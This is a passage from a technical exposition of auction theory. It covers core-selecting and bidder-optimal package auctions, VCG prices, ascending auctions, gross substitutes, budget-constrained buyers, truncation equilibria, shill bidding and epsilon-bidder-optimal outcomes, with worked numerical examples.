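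When one seller owns both houses, as in the auctions discussed so far, the core is larger. The price of A can be anything from 1 to 10 and the price of B from 0 to 7, in any combination. For example, prices of 1 for A and 7 for B are in the core. Buyer 2 would rather have A at 1, but the seller already receives 8, which is the most it could get by selling A to buyer 2 alone. The lowest core prices are still 1 for A and 0 for B.

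### Why single-item buyers report truthfully

Prices of 1 and 0 are also the VCG prices. Without buyer 1, buyer 2 would take A, worth 8 to it, instead of B, worth 7, so buyer 1 pays 1, the value that buyer 2 loses. Buyer 1 gets A whether or not buyer 2 is there, so buyer 2 pays nothing. Demange and, independently, Leonard (1983), in *Elicitation of Honest Preferences for the Assignment of Individuals to Positions*, proved that the lowest core prices always give each buyer its marginal contribution.

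Truthful reporting is therefore a best strategy. For single-item buyers, this is because the price buyer i faces for an item is the value the other buyers would lose if that item disappeared, which is the most they could create with all the items minus the most they could create without that one. Neither amount depends on buyer i's own report.

Each buyer thus faces a menu of prices that its own report cannot change. Buyer 1 can have A for 1, gaining 9, or B for 0, gaining 6. Buyer 2 can have A for 4, gaining 4, or B for 0, gaining 7. The efficient allocation gives each buyer the item on which it gains most at these prices, so a false report cannot get the buyer anything better.

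### An ascending auction that finds the lowest prices

The auctioneer does not need to ask for everybody's values. Demange, Gale and Sotomayor, in *Multi-Item Auctions*, describe an auction that starts with low prices and raises them step by step until it reaches the lowest core prices. Murota and Shioura (2026), in *Extension of Excess Demand Ascending Auction to Multi-Demand Model*, set out its steps for values in whole numbers:

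1. The auctioneer starts with prices no higher than the lowest core prices, for example zero.
2. Each bidder names every item that would give it the highest payoff at the current prices. If no item would give it a positive payoff, buying nothing is also among its choices.
3. The auctioneer looks for an overdemanded set, which is a set of items with more bidders who want only items in it than there are items.
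4. If there is one, the auctioneer picks a minimal overdemanded set, meaning one that contains no smaller overdemanded set, and raises the price of each item in it by 1. The bidders then name their items again.
5. If there is none, the auction ends, and each bidder gets one of its choices.

When both prices are zero, the two buyers above want only A. The price of A rises to 1, where buyer 2 becomes indifferent between the houses and the auction ends. The steps are easier to see with a third buyer who values B at 5 and A at 0.

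| Prices of A and B | Buyer 1 wants | Buyer 2 wants | Buyer 3 wants | Prices that rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | A | A | B | A |
| 1, 0 | A | A or B | B | A and B |
| 2, 1 up to 5, 4 | A | A or B | B | A and B |
| 6, 5 | A | A or B | B or nothing | none |

Buyer 1 gets A for 6 and buyer 2 gets B for 5. These are again the VCG prices. Although buyer 3 does not want A, its arrival raises the price of A from 1 to 6, because buyer 2 turns to A when B becomes expensive. Núñez and Rafels report that an extra buyer in such a market never makes an existing buyer better off or a seller worse off. In VCG auctions of complementary goods, by contrast, an extra bidder can reduce revenue to zero.

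The set in step 4 has to be minimal. If three bidders want only A and nobody wants B, A and B together are overdemanded, since three bidders want only items from a set of two. Raising both prices would give B a positive price even though nobody wants it.

If the auction always raises prices on a minimal overdemanded set, no price rises above its lowest core level. Suppose the next price rise would take some items above their lowest core prices, and call those items T. Consider the bidders who want only items in the chosen set and want at least one item in T. At the lowest core prices, these bidders would want only items in T, because the items in T cost the same as now, the rest of the chosen set costs more, and nothing outside it is cheaper. There can be at most as many of these bidders as items in T, since otherwise the lowest core prices could not satisfy them all. If T is the whole chosen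 set, these bidders outnumber its items, which contradicts that limit. Otherwise, removing T and these bidders leaves a smaller set that is still overdemanded, so the chosen set was not minimal.

Minimal overdemanded sets can be hard to find, and raising the price of one small set at a time can take many rounds. Murota and Shioura describe a later result that lets the auctioneer raise prices on any set in which every part is also in excess demand. Choosing the largest such set minimizes the number of rounds.

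### When buyers are substitutes

In an auction with one seller, a bidder's VCG payoff is the most it can get in any core outcome, so one core outcome is best for every bidder exactly when the VCG outcome is in the core.

We can turn this into a condition on the coalition values. Let m_T = w(N) − w(N∖T) be the value lost by removing a group T of bidders, and let mᵢ be the loss from removing bidder i alone, which is its VCG payoff. The core constraint for the bidders outside T limits the total payoff of T to m_T. The VCG payoffs satisfy all these constraints when

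$$m_T \ge \sum_{i \in T} m_i \quad \text{for every group } T.$$

Maniyar calls buyers substitutes when this holds, and credits Bikhchandani and Ostroy with the theorem that it holds if and only if the VCG outcome is in the core. Ausubel and Milgrom also studied the question. If buyers are substitutes, the limits on individual payoffs imply all the other core constraints, so the core contains every division of w(N) in which no payoff is negative and no bidder gets more than its VCG payoff.

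Buyers who each want only one item always satisfy the condition. Shapley and Shubik show that a buyer adds no more value when another buyer is already present than when that other buyer is absent. So if we remove a group of buyers one by one, each removal reduces total value by at least as much as removing that buyer alone from the full set. In the example with two houses, removing both buyers reduces total value by 17, while removing each alone reduces it by 9 and 7, which add up to 16.

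The five-bidder auction violates the condition. Removing bidder 1 lowers the total value by 40 and removing bidder 2 lowers it by 80, but removing both lowers it by only 100, because the seller can then sell the pair to bidder 3 for 60. Without bidder 3, the seller would get only 40 from bidders 4 and 5, so removing bidders 1 and 2 would lower the total value by 120. Prices of 20 each would then be best for both winners.

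Buyers are substitutes if the goods are substitutes for every bidder, meaning that a higher price for one good never lowers a bidder's demand for another. Kelso and Crawford introduced this condition, called gross substitutes, for a labour market in which firms hire sets of workers. It applies to each bidder's values separately.

The value a bidder adds to a group is what its goods are worth to it, minus what the others lose by giving them up. Under gross substitutes, a newcomer who takes some of the goods pushes the other bidders towards the remaining ones. They then lose at least as much as before by giving those up, so another bidder adds no more value than it did. When goods are complements, a newcomer can have the opposite effect. In the five-bidder example, when bidder 2 takes B, bidder 3 no longer wants A. The others then lose less by giving up A, so bidder 1 adds more value.

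Bidder 3 is the only bidder in the example who violates gross substitutes. If A costs 30 and B costs 20, bidder 3 buys both and gains 10. If the price of B rises to 40, the pair costs 70 but is worth only 60 to bidder 3, who then buys neither, although the price of A has not changed.

Buyers can still be substitutes when some bidder sees the goods as complements. If bidder 3 had bid 40 or less for the pair, removing bidders 1 and 2 would have lost 120, and the VCG outcome would have been in the core. But an auctioneer who has to set the rules before seeing the bids cannot count on this. Ausubel and Milgrom show that gross substitutes is sufficient, and also necessary in the sense that if the auctioneer also admits bidders who violate it, the VCG outcome is outside the core for some combinations of bids.

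### Bidders who want several items

When bidders want more than one item, gross substitutes still makes the VCG outcome best for every bidder, but the lowest item prices can be higher than the VCG prices. Suppose the seller has two identical items. Buyer 1 values one at 10 and both at 16, and buyer 2 wants only one, at 4. Buyer 1 should get both, and the VCG price for the two is 4, the value buyer 2 loses. If each item has its own price, each must cost at least 4 to keep buyer 2 from wanting one, so buyer 1 pays at least 8.

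This gives buyer 1 a reason to understate its demand. If it asks for only one item, each buyer gets one at a price of zero, and buyer 1 gains 10 instead of the 8 it would gain by asking for both. Gul and Stacchetti extend the ascending auction to all gross-substitutes values. They show that truthful bidding is an equilibrium of this auction if the lowest item prices equal the VCG payments.

*The Multiple-partners Assignment Game with Heterogeneous Sales and Multi-unit Demands* reports that in markets with several sellers, the equilibrium prices still form a lattice with a lowest point, but the buyers' payoffs do not inherit this order. Robles and Núñez (2014) prove in *One-seller assignment markets with multi-unit demands* that with one seller, the core payoffs do form a lattice, which contains the outcome where every buyer gets its marginal contribution.

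In matching without money, Roth (1985) found that colleges with several places lose some of the advantages that single-place colleges have. No stable procedure guarantees that ranking students truthfully is a best strategy for them, and all the colleges may prefer some unstable assignment to the stable assignment that is best for them.

### Budget limits

All these results assume that bidders can pay up to their full value. With budget limits, even the sale of one item may have no outcome that is best for every bidder. Batziou, Bichler and Fichtl (2022), in *Core-Stability in Assignment Markets with Financially Constrained Buyers*, give an example with two bidders who value an item at 6 and 10 but can each pay only 1. Whichever bidder gets the item at a price of 1, the other cannot offer more. Both outcomes are in the core, and each is best for a different bidder. Selling to the first bidder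 creates 6 in value instead of 10, so a core outcome no longer has to be efficient.

The paper proves that no mechanism for single-item bidders with budget limits can both always pick a core outcome and make truthful reporting a best strategy. The one-item example shows why, if bidders can misstate their budgets. Suppose one bidder can pay 1 and the other can pay more. The bidder with the larger budget must win, at a price between 1 and its reported budget. If the price were above 1, this bidder could pay less by reporting a budget barely above 1, so a truthful mechanism must charge exactly 1. But if both budgets are 1, the loser could report a budget of 2 and win at a price of 1, which it can afford.

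Aggarwal and colleagues found a procedure that gives a bidder-optimal outcome and rewards truthful reports, provided the values and budgets are in "general position", which rules out certain coincidences such as the tie in this example. Batziou and colleagues say that this condition is hard to check and that the auctioneer usually does not know beforehand whether it holds.

They propose an ascending auction that asks bidders only which items they want at the current prices. The auctioneer sometimes has to choose which bidder to exclude from an item. If this never happens, the result is a core outcome with the highest value of any core outcome. Otherwise the value can be arbitrarily low. The auctioneer can easily check afterwards whether such a choice was needed. Finding the highest-value core outcome is NP-complete even when the auctioneer knows all values and budgets.

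### Divisible goods and exchanges

In many markets for spectrum, water rights or fishing rights, some participants already own some of the goods and might sell as well as buy. Rostek and Yoder study such markets for perfectly divisible goods in *Reallocative Auctions and Core Selection* (2025). A truthful auction that always picks a core outcome must give the same result as VCG, so they ask when the VCG outcome is in the core. They find that gross substitutes is neither sufficient nor necessary for this.

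In their simplest example, an auctioneer sells one unit of a good to three bidders. Bidders 1 and 2 each value a quantity q at 4q − q²/2, and bidder 3 values it at 2q − q²/2, where a negative quantity means the bidder sells. The efficient allocation gives bidders 1 and 2 one unit each and has bidder 3 sell one unit, for a total value of 4.5. Under VCG, each bidder receives its marginal contribution of 0.75, which leaves 2.25 for the auctioneer. The auctioneer and bidder 1 together receive 3, but they could create 3.5 by trading alone, so they would gain by breaking away.

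The substitutes condition fails here because a buyer and a seller help each other. Removing either bidder 2 or bidder 3 loses 0.75, but removing both loses only 1. The auctioneer pays 3.25 for bidder 3's unit and charges bidders 1 and 2 only 2.75 each, so it loses money on the unit it resells.

Rostek and Yoder conclude that the main obstacle in these markets is differences among the bidders. They prove that the VCG outcome is in the core if two conditions hold. First, before the auction, all bidders place the same value on a little more of each good, so they have nothing to gain by trading among themselves. Second, there is a set of packages that all the bidders value independently of one another.

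For spectrum in Los Angeles and Chicago, for example, one package might be a unit in both cities and the other a swap of a unit in Chicago for one in Los Angeles. The VCG outcome is then in the core even though some bidders may see the two cities as complements and others as substitutes. The result also holds if the conditions are only approximately true. But if the bidders' marginal values differ before the auction, some quantity for sale always puts the VCG outcome outside the core for some set of participants. The VCG outcome is therefore less likely to be in the core when an auction is meant mainly to correct a poor initial allocation than when it mainly sells new supply.

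A gas shipper needs capacity on every pipeline section of a route, so the sections are complements. But Csáji and Csercsik (2026), in *Auction-based allocation of routes in capacity-constrained networks*, prove that the VCG outcome is in the core if every source is open to all bidders at the same price and bidders do not care where their gas comes from. Optimal flows can then avoid sending gas both ways through the same pipe, and the bidders compete for capacity as substitutes.

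This can fail if some bidders have access only to particular sources, for instance under long-term contracts. Suppose a pipe can carry one unit in either direction, and opposite flows cancel. One bidder has gas in the west and needs two units in the east, and the other has gas in the east and needs two units in the west. If each unit is worth 10 and there are no other costs, either bidder alone can create a value of 10, but together they can ship all four units and create 40. Each bidder's marginal contribution is 30, so VCG would make the auctioneer pay them 20 in total. For such networks, Csáji and Csercsik propose prices based on the scarcity of capacity at each point. These prices always give a core outcome, but truthful bidding is no longer always a best strategy.

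## What bidder-optimality does for incentives when bidders know each other's values

In the five-bidder example, no core outcome gives both winners their VCG payoffs. An auction that always picks core outcomes therefore cannot make truthful bidding a best strategy in every case. Day and Milgrom work out how much a bidder can gain from a false bid, and what happens when every bidder tries to do so. Their equilibrium results mostly assume that bidders know each other's values, which makes the problem easier than the one most real bidders face.

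### The best reply to the other bids

If the other bidders' bids are fixed and bidder i knows them, the most it can get in every core-selecting auction is its VCG payoff. It can get this payoff with a truncation, a bid that lowers the reported value of every package by the same amount, in this case the VCG payoff.

In the five-bidder example, bidder 1's VCG payoff is 40, so it lowers its bid for A from 60 to 20, which ties with bidder 4's bid for A. If the auctioneer breaks the tie in bidder 1's favour, bidder 1 pays 20 under any core rule, including charging winners their bids and minimizing revenue over the core. This is because the price cannot exceed bidder 1's bid, and in the core it cannot be below bidder 4's.

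The first half of the proof shows that bidder i cannot get more. We compute coalition values from bidder i's true values and the others' bids. Whatever bidder i reports, the seller and the other bidders together get at least w(N∖{i}) in any core outcome, so the cap on bidder i's payoff still holds.

No winner pays more than its bid, so if bidder i lowers all its bids by its VCG payoff and wins, it keeps at least that payoff. The best allocation that includes bidder i is now worth w(N) minus its VCG payoff, which equals w(N∖{i}), the value of the best allocation without it. Bidder i wins this tie. If the auctioneer broke ties differently, bidder i could bid slightly more and lose only that small difference.

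A bidder who lowers every bid by the same amount is setting a profit target, and its ranking of packages stays the same. Suppose a seller has two identical items and winners pay their bids. Buyer 1 values one item at 10 and both at 16, and buyer 2 bids 4 for one. If buyer 1 wants a profit of 3, it can bid 7 for one item and 13 for both. It then wins both, because 13 exceeds 7 + 4, and gains 3. If it lowers only its bid for the pair, to 13, the auctioneer sells one item to each buyer for 10 + 4, and buyer 1 gains nothing because it pays its full value of 10.

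### How much a bidder can gain

If the other bidders are truthful, the most a bidder can gain by misreporting is its VCG payoff minus its truthful payoff. The table shows this maximum gain for some of the core outcomes an auctioneer could pick in the five-bidder example.

| Payoffs under truthful bids | Bidder 1's possible gain | Bidder 2's possible gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), winners pay their bids | 40 | 80 | 120 |
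| (40, 0) | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| (30, 70) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| (40, 60) | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| (20, 80) | 20 | 0 | 20 |

At (30, 70), for example, bidder 1 pays 30 if it bids truthfully and 20 if it bids 20. The lower bid raises bidder 2's payment from 30 to 40, so bidder 1's gain comes from bidder 2 and the seller still receives 60.

Day and Milgrom prove that a core-selecting auction minimizes bidders' possible gains from misreporting if and only if it always picks a bidder-optimal outcome. Minimizing here means that no other core-selecting auction reduces one bidder's possible gain without increasing another's. A bidder's largest possible gain is its VCG payoff minus its payoff from bidding truthfully. The VCG payoff is the same in every core-selecting auction, so the only way to reduce the gain is to raise the truthful payoff. An auction can do this for one bidder without lowering another's truthful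 payoff if and only if some core outcome is better for that bidder and no worse for the rest, which means the current outcome is not bidder-optimal.

If one bidder values a single item at 10 and its rival values it at 8, selling to the first bidder at any price from 8 to 10 is a core outcome. A first-price auction charges the winner 10 if it bids truthfully, so it could gain up to 2 by lowering its bid toward 8. A second-price auction charges it 8, the bidder-optimal price, so it gains nothing by bidding untruthfully.

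The theorem does not rank bidder-optimal outcomes. In the earlier example with three winners, each winner's VCG payoff is 10. With payoffs of (0, 10, 10), the most that each winner could gain by changing their own bid adds up to 10. With (10, 0, 0) it adds up to 20, but moving between the two in either direction makes some winner worse off. Only minimum-revenue outcomes minimize this total, because they give the bidders the highest total payoff. These comparisons use the largest possible gain, whereas some pricing rules are designed to reduce the gain from small changes in a bid.

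The result also assumes that a bidder can submit any bid. Prasad and colleagues study auctions in which the auctioneer knows something about the bidders' values. Suppose that in the five-bidder example the auctioneer knows that bidder 1 values A at 50 or more, and so rejects any lower bid from bidder 1. The auctioneer can then charge 50 for A and 20 for B. These prices give a core outcome, and neither winner can lower its price by changing its bid.

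The price of 50 is a "weakest type" price, which measures bidder 1's contribution by comparison with the lowest value bidder 1 could plausibly have, instead of with bidder 1 being absent. If weakest-type prices fall outside the core, no core-selecting auction makes truthful bidding a best strategy. If they fall inside it, either they are the only core prices that make truthful bidding a best strategy or infinitely many others do too. In the example, any price for A from 40 to 50 would work.

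### When truthful bidding is an equilibrium

If the VCG outcome is in the core, it is the only bidder-optimal outcome, so every bidder-optimal auction picks it. Truthful bidders then get their VCG payoffs, which are the most they could get, so truthful bidding is an equilibrium. If bidder 3 valued the pair at 40 instead of 60, every bidder-optimal auction would charge 20 for each item, and neither winner could gain by bidding less. In a pay-your-bid auction, the winners could still gain up to 40 and 80 by bidding less than their values.

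If the VCG outcome is in the core for all the values that the bidders might have, as it is when the goods are substitutes for every bidder, then a bidder who expects the others to be truthful has no incentive to misreport, even without knowing their values.

Truthful bidding is a best reply to truthful bids in a bidder-optimal auction, but not to every set of bids, so this guarantee is weaker than VCG's. If bidder 3 valued the pair at 40 but bid 60 for it, the winners would again have to pay 60 between them, and at least one of them could gain by lowering its bid.

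Day and Milgrom argue that incentives can work well in practice even when a mechanism sometimes rewards false reports, because profitable misreports may be too hard to find. Their example is the algorithm that the National Resident Matching Program used before 1998 to assign new doctors to American hospitals. Truthful ranking was not always best for the doctors, but Roth and Peranson found that few of them could have gained by misreporting and that trying to do so was risky. This gives some reason to want the possible gains from misreporting to be small, but it doesn't show how large a gain has to be before bidders in a spectrum auction, who have money and advisers, look for it.

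### Equilibria in truncations

If each winner in the five-bidder example makes its best reply to truthful bids, both bid 20 and lose to bidder 3, so they have to aim for payoffs that are compatible with each other.

Day and Milgrom show that bidders can reach any bidder-optimal outcome in equilibrium by using their payoffs at that outcome as profit targets. If each bidder bids below its values by its target, the bids form an equilibrium of every core-selecting auction, and the bidders and the seller receive the payoffs of that outcome. The items also go to the bidders who create the most value, provided that ties go to the efficient allocation.

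If the winners' target payoffs are (30, 70), bidder 1 bids 60 − 30 = 30 for A, and bidder 2 bids 100 − 70 = 30 for B. The losing bidders have target payoffs of zero, so they bid their full values. The two winners' bids total 60, which ties bidder 3's bid for the pair.

| Bidder | Why it cannot gain by changing its bid |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 30 it loses to bidder 3. Above 30 it still pays at least 30, because bidder 2 bids only 30 of the 60 needed. |
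| 2 | The same reasoning applies to B. |
| 3 | It can win only by beating a total of 60, and the pair is worth 60 to it. |
| 4 | To win A alongside bidder 2's bid of 30 for B, it would have to pay at least 30 for an item worth 20 to it. |
| 5 | It would have to pay at least 30 for B, which is also worth 20 to it. |

The general proof uses the tight-coalition test. Let π₀ be the seller's revenue at the bidder-optimal outcome, and suppose each bidder bids its values minus its target payoff. By the core constraints, no allocation then totals more than π₀, and the efficient allocation totals exactly π₀. For each bidder j, some tight coalition without j has bids that also total π₀, so j cannot win its package for less than its current bid. If j raised its bids to its true values, the highest total would rise by at most j's target payoff, so that payoff is the most j can earn against these bids.

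The tight coalitions are necessary for equilibrium. Suppose the winners aimed for (20, 60), which is in the core but not bidder-optimal. Each would bid 40. Bidder 1 could then lower its bid to 20 and the winners would still tie with bidder 3, so these bids are not an equilibrium.

At these equilibria, the payment rule makes no difference, and the payoffs are bidder-optimal even under pay-your-bid pricing. With bids of 30 and 30, the only core prices are 30 and 30, so a pay-your-bid auction and a minimum-revenue auction both raise 60. An auctioneer who switches from bidder-optimal to pay-your-bid prices in the hope of raising 160 gains nothing if the bidders know each other's values and play this equilibrium.

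B. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston found these equilibria in menu auctions in 1986. In a menu auction, each bidder offers a list of payments, one for each decision the auctioneer could make. The auctioneer picks the decision with the highest total and collects the offers for it. For example, the bidders could be interest groups and the decision a public policy. A package auction in which winners pay their bids is a special case. Bernheim and Whinston called truncations "truthful" strategies because the differences between a bidder's offers reflect the true differences between its values. Day and Milgrom extend the result from this pay-your-bid rule to all core-selecting auctions.

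Ausubel and Milgrom, in *Ascending Proxy Auctions*, reach the same payoffs with a different auction. Each bidder reports its values to a proxy, which bids for it in rounds. After each round, the seller provisionally accepts the best combination of all the bids made so far. If a bidder is not among the provisional winners, its proxy makes the new bid that would give the bidder the highest payoff. The auction ends when no proxy makes a new bid. The outcome is always in the core computed from the reported values. The equilibria that meet an extra requirement on strategies produce exactly the bidder-optimal outcomes.

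### The parallel with stable matching

Day and Milgrom find a counterpart in matching theory for each of these results. In Gale and Shapley's example with three men and three women, a woman could get her first choice by listing only that man. Such a list is a truncation, which keeps her true ranking but declares the men she likes less unacceptable. Roth and Peranson showed for one algorithm that a fully informed participant can always get their best stable partner this way, and Day and Milgrom point out that the proof works for every mechanism that always picks a stable match. The best stable partner corresponds to a bidder's VCG payoff in an auction.

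The equilibria are also similar in the marriage problem. For any stable match, if everyone declares unacceptable all partners worse than the one they have in it, their reports are an equilibrium of every stable mechanism. Men cannot gain by misreporting in a mechanism that gives them their best stable match, just as bidders cannot in a bidder-optimal auction when the VCG outcome is in the core. Day and Milgrom write that the deeper reasons for the similarity remain to be explored. Payments alone cannot explain it, since the marriage problem has none.

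### Shill bids and disqualified bidders

A bidder can also pose as several bidders. Day and Milgrom show how this can go wrong under VCG with an auction of two identical items. Bidder 1 would pay up to 10 for the pair and nothing for one item. Bidders 2 and 3 would each pay up to 10 for one item and nothing extra for a second. They win one item each, and both VCG prices are zero.

If the seller disqualifies bidder 3, the total price rises to 10. Sellers can often do this because they make the final checks on winners' finances after the bidding. In American spectrum auctions, bidders submit a short form beforehand, and the winners submit a long one that the regulator checks in detail.

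If a single firm controls bidders 2 and 3, the two items are worth 20 to it. It would pay 10, the value that bidder 1 loses, if it bid under one name, but it pays nothing if it bids under two. Bids under a false name are called shill bids, but the problem does not require secrecy. AT&T, Cingular, T-Mobile, Sprint and Leap Wireless have all at times had contracts with, or financial interests in, several bidders in the same spectrum auction.

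In a Vickrey auction, shill bids can even let a bidder win when it would otherwise lose. In an example by Ausubel and Milgrom, one bidder would pay up to $2 billion for a pair of spectrum licences. A rival values each licence at $0.5 billion and the pair at $1 billion, so it should lose. But if the rival enters under two names and each bids $2 billion for one licence, it wins both and pays nothing.

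Core prices remove these opportunities. In Day and Milgrom's example, bidders 2 and 3 must together pay at least the 10 that bidder 1 offers, and at a bidder-optimal outcome they pay exactly 10. Disqualifying bidder 3 would not raise that price, and a firm could not lower it by splitting into two bidders. In the licence example, the two names would together have to pay $2 billion for licences worth $1 billion to the firm behind them.

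Bidder-optimal core outcomes also change the incentive to merge. Suppose two firms each value one licence at $2 billion, and combining their operations would add X to the total. Under VCG they pay nothing if they stay separate and $2 billion if they merge, so merging is profitable only if X is more than $2 billion. At a bidder-optimal core outcome, truthful bidders pay $2 billion in total either way, so merging is profitable whenever X is positive.

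Day and Milgrom prove that core-selecting auctions are the only efficient ones with this kind of protection. An efficient auction has the property that **no bidder can ever earn more than its VCG payoff by using shills** if and only if it is core-selecting. To see why, let T be any group of bidders, who might all be shills for one firm. If the firm had bid under one name with the group's combined bids, its VCG payoff would have been w(N) − w(N∖T). The property therefore requires

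$$\sum_{i \in T} \pi_i \le w(N) - w(N \setminus T) \quad \text{for every group } T.$$

This is the core constraint for the bidders outside T. Because the auctioneer can't tell which bidders might be shills, it has to satisfy the constraint for every group. Together with efficiency, this puts the outcome in the core.

The theorem caps a bidder's payoff at its VCG payoff but does not rule out every profitable shill. A bidder that reports truthfully under its own name may get less than its VCG payoff, and a shill might bring it closer. But a bidder that knows the others' bids can get its full VCG payoff by truncation, so it never needs a shill.

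### Can higher bids lower the seller's revenue?

Under VCG, revenue can fall when a bidder joins or raises its bid, which is why the seller in the example gains by disqualifying bidder 3. Day and Milgrom claim that revenue cannot fall in this way in an auction that always picks a minimum-revenue core outcome. In *Incentives in Core-Selecting Auctions* (2006), they present this property as a way to remove distortions from the process of admitting bidders.

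The claim is true for two goods but not in general. Take three items and four bidders.

| Bidder | Package | Bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 12 |
| 2 | C | 12 |
| 3 | A and B together | 10 |
| 4 | B and C together | 10 |

Bidders 1 and 2 win, for a total value of 24, and B stays unsold. Bidder 1 must pay 10 to beat bidder 3, and bidder 2 must pay 10 to beat bidder 4, so the lowest core revenue is 20.

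Suppose bidder 5 arrives and bids 10 for B alone. Bidders 1, 2 and 5 win, and w(N) rises to 34. Both losing bidders need B, so if bidder 5 pays 10 for it, that is enough to outbid them both, and bidders 1 and 2 pay nothing. The lowest core revenue falls from 20 to 10, so the seller would earn more by disqualifying bidder 5. Bidders 1 and 2 would save 10 between them by jointly paying for a shill to make bidder 5's bid, although neither would gain by paying for it alone.

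Day and Milgrom argue that higher bids raise w(N), from which the bidders' payoffs are subtracted to give the revenue, and also raise the coalition values w(S), which tightens the core constraints. But each constraint limits the payoffs of the bidders outside S to w(N) − w(S), so a higher w(N) loosens every constraint. The bidders' total payoff can then rise by more than w(N) does. In the example, w(N) rises by 10, while the highest total payoff rises by 20, from 4 to 24.

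A different bidder-optimal rule could avoid the drop in this case by charging 10 for A, 10 for C and zero for B after bidder 5 arrives, which keeps revenue at 20. However, Lamy (2010), in *Core-selecting package auctions: a comment on revenue-monotonicity*, proves that with three or more goods and unrestricted values, no bidder-optimal rule avoids such drops in every case. Every bidder-optimal rule avoids them when there are two goods, or when the coalition values are submodular, meaning that a bidder never adds more value to a group than to a smaller group within it.

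Some core-selecting auctions that are not bidder-optimal guarantee that extra bids never reduce revenue. The simplest is the pay-your-bid auction, where revenue equals w(N). Hartline and colleagues credit Lamy, and Marissa Beck and Marion Ott, with proposing core-selecting rules of this kind. An auctioneer selling three or more goods therefore has to choose between this revenue guarantee and a guarantee that bidders have the least to gain from misreporting.

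Beck (2013), in *Essays on core-selecting auctions*, also questions how far bidder-optimal auctions improve on VCG. She studies goods that are neither substitutes nor complements for any bidder, and finds that revenue in both kinds of auction can then be low and can fall as bids rise.

### Many equilibria

Bidder-optimal auctions can have equilibria other than the truncation equilibria. If ties go to the efficient allocation, each row of the table below is a full-information equilibrium of every bidder-optimal auction in the five-bidder example.

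| Bids | Who wins | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Bidders 1 and 2 bid 30 each, and the others bid their values | 1 and 2 | 60 |
| Bidder 3 bids 160 for the pair, and the others bid their values | 1 and 2 | 160 |
| Bidders 1 and 2 bid their values, and the others bid nothing | 1 and 2 | 0 |
| Bidder 3 bids 200 for the pair, and the others bid nothing | 3 | 0 |

In the second row, the winners' combined bids only just match bidder 3's bid, so they must pay their full values. Bidder 3 would pay far too much if it won, but it loses. In the third row, the losing bidders would have to pay more than their values to win, so staying out does not hurt them. In the last row, bidder 3 creates only 60 of value, but any other bidder would have to pay 200 to displace it.

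Beck proves that this holds in general. Bidder-optimal auctions and VCG have the same full-information equilibrium outcomes, which include any assignment of the goods at any prices that do not exceed the winners' values. So an equilibrium with bidder-optimal payoffs always exists, but equilibrium alone does not predict bidder-optimal payoffs, core payoffs or even an efficient sale. *Incentives for Overbidding in Minimum-Revenue Core-Selecting Auctions* (Ott and Beck, 2013) shows that minimum-revenue auctions always have equilibria in which some bidders bid more than their values, as bidder 3 does in the second row, and that these equilibria can raise more revenue than the truncation equilibria.

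The case for expecting truncations is that they are simple and safe. A bidder with a profit target never pays more than a package is worth to it, whatever the others do. In the second row, by contrast, bidder 3 would pay 120 for a pair worth 60 to it if bidder 1 dropped out. But the bidders must still agree on the targets. Bidder 1 prefers the equilibrium with payoffs (40, 60) and bidder 2 prefers (20, 80), and they cannot tell from the values alone which one to play.

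## Epsilon-bidder-optimal outcomes and how to compute them

An auctioneer has to calculate bidder-optimal prices from the bids. A spectrum regulator can take days to do this, but a search engine selling advertising has a fraction of a second. Some methods search for the boundary of the core step by step and stop slightly short of it. Hartline and colleagues therefore define a slightly weaker property, ε-bidder-optimality, and give an algorithm that always finds an outcome with this property within a known number of steps.

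### The definition

Take a number ε > 0. The bidders' payoffs π are ε-bidder-optimal if they are in the core computed from the submitted bids and no other core point π′ satisfies

$$\pi'_i \ge \pi_i \ \text{ for every bidder } i \quad\text{and}\quad \pi'_j > \pi_j + \epsilon \ \text{ for at least one bidder } j.$$

An ε-bidder-optimal outcome must still satisfy every core constraint in full, but each bidder's payoff may be up to ε below the most it could get without lowering another bidder's payoff. In the five-bidder example, payoffs of (29, 70) are 1-bidder-optimal because each winner could gain 1, but no more, while the other's payoff stays the same.

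Game theorists also use an approximate core, which instead relaxes stability by allowing a coalition to gain up to ε by breaking away. At (40, 61) the winners pay 59 in total, and bidder 3 offered 60, so bidder 3 and the seller could gain 1 by trading with each other. This point is in the approximate core for ε = 1, but it is outside the core, so it is not ε-bidder-optimal for any ε. At (29, 70) the winners pay 61, so the seller and a losing bidder could not gain by trading with each other. The error in an ε-bidder-optimal outcome always favours the seller.

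### What the definition implies

The tight-coalition test carries over almost unchanged. A coalition S is ε-tight if the slack in its core constraint is at most ε:

$$w(N) - w(S) - \sum_{i \notin S} \pi_i \le \epsilon$$

**A core outcome is ε-bidder-optimal exactly when, for every bidder, some ε-tight coalition leaves that bidder out.**

As in the earlier proof, the most a bidder can gain without making any other bidder worse off is the smallest slack among the coalitions that leave it out. This gain exceeds ε exactly when none of those coalitions is ε-tight.

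Every ε-bidder-optimal outcome is close to an exactly bidder-optimal one. To find it, we raise the bidders' payoffs one after another as far as the core allows. No bidder gains more than ε, since a larger gain would contradict the definition of ε-bidder-optimality. The seller therefore receives at most ε per winner more at the ε-bidder-optimal outcome than at the bidder-optimal one. The difference can be exactly this large. If bidder 3 had bid only 40 for the pair, the bidder-optimal payoffs would be (40, 80). Payoffs of (39, 79) would then be 1-bidder-optimal, and the seller would receive 42 instead of 40.

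The converse fails, because a core outcome can be within ε of a bidder-optimal one for every bidder without being ε-bidder-optimal. In the original example, (29, 69) is within 1 of (30, 70) for both winners. But bidder 1's payoff alone could rise by 2, from 29 to 31, and the outcome would still be in the core. The two winners' shortfalls of 1 add up to a slack of 2 in bidder 3's constraint, and either winner could gain all of it.

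The equilibrium result from the previous section also holds to within ε. If each bidder lowers its bids by its payoff at an ε-bidder-optimal outcome, the same proof applies, except that the best allocation without bidder j may now total up to ε less than the seller's revenue. Bidder j can then earn at most πⱼ + ε and already earns at least πⱼ, so no bidder can gain more than ε by changing its bid. This is called an ε-equilibrium. At (29, 70), for instance, the winners bid 31 and 30, and in a pay-your-bid auction bidder 1 could gain 1 by lowering its bid to 30.

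### Finding a violated core constraint

Each coalition has its own core constraint, so an auction with thirty bidders has more than a billion. Writing down the constraint for a coalition S requires computing w(S), which means finding the best allocation for S. Day and Raghavan show that finding a core outcome is NP-hard whenever finding the efficient allocation is.

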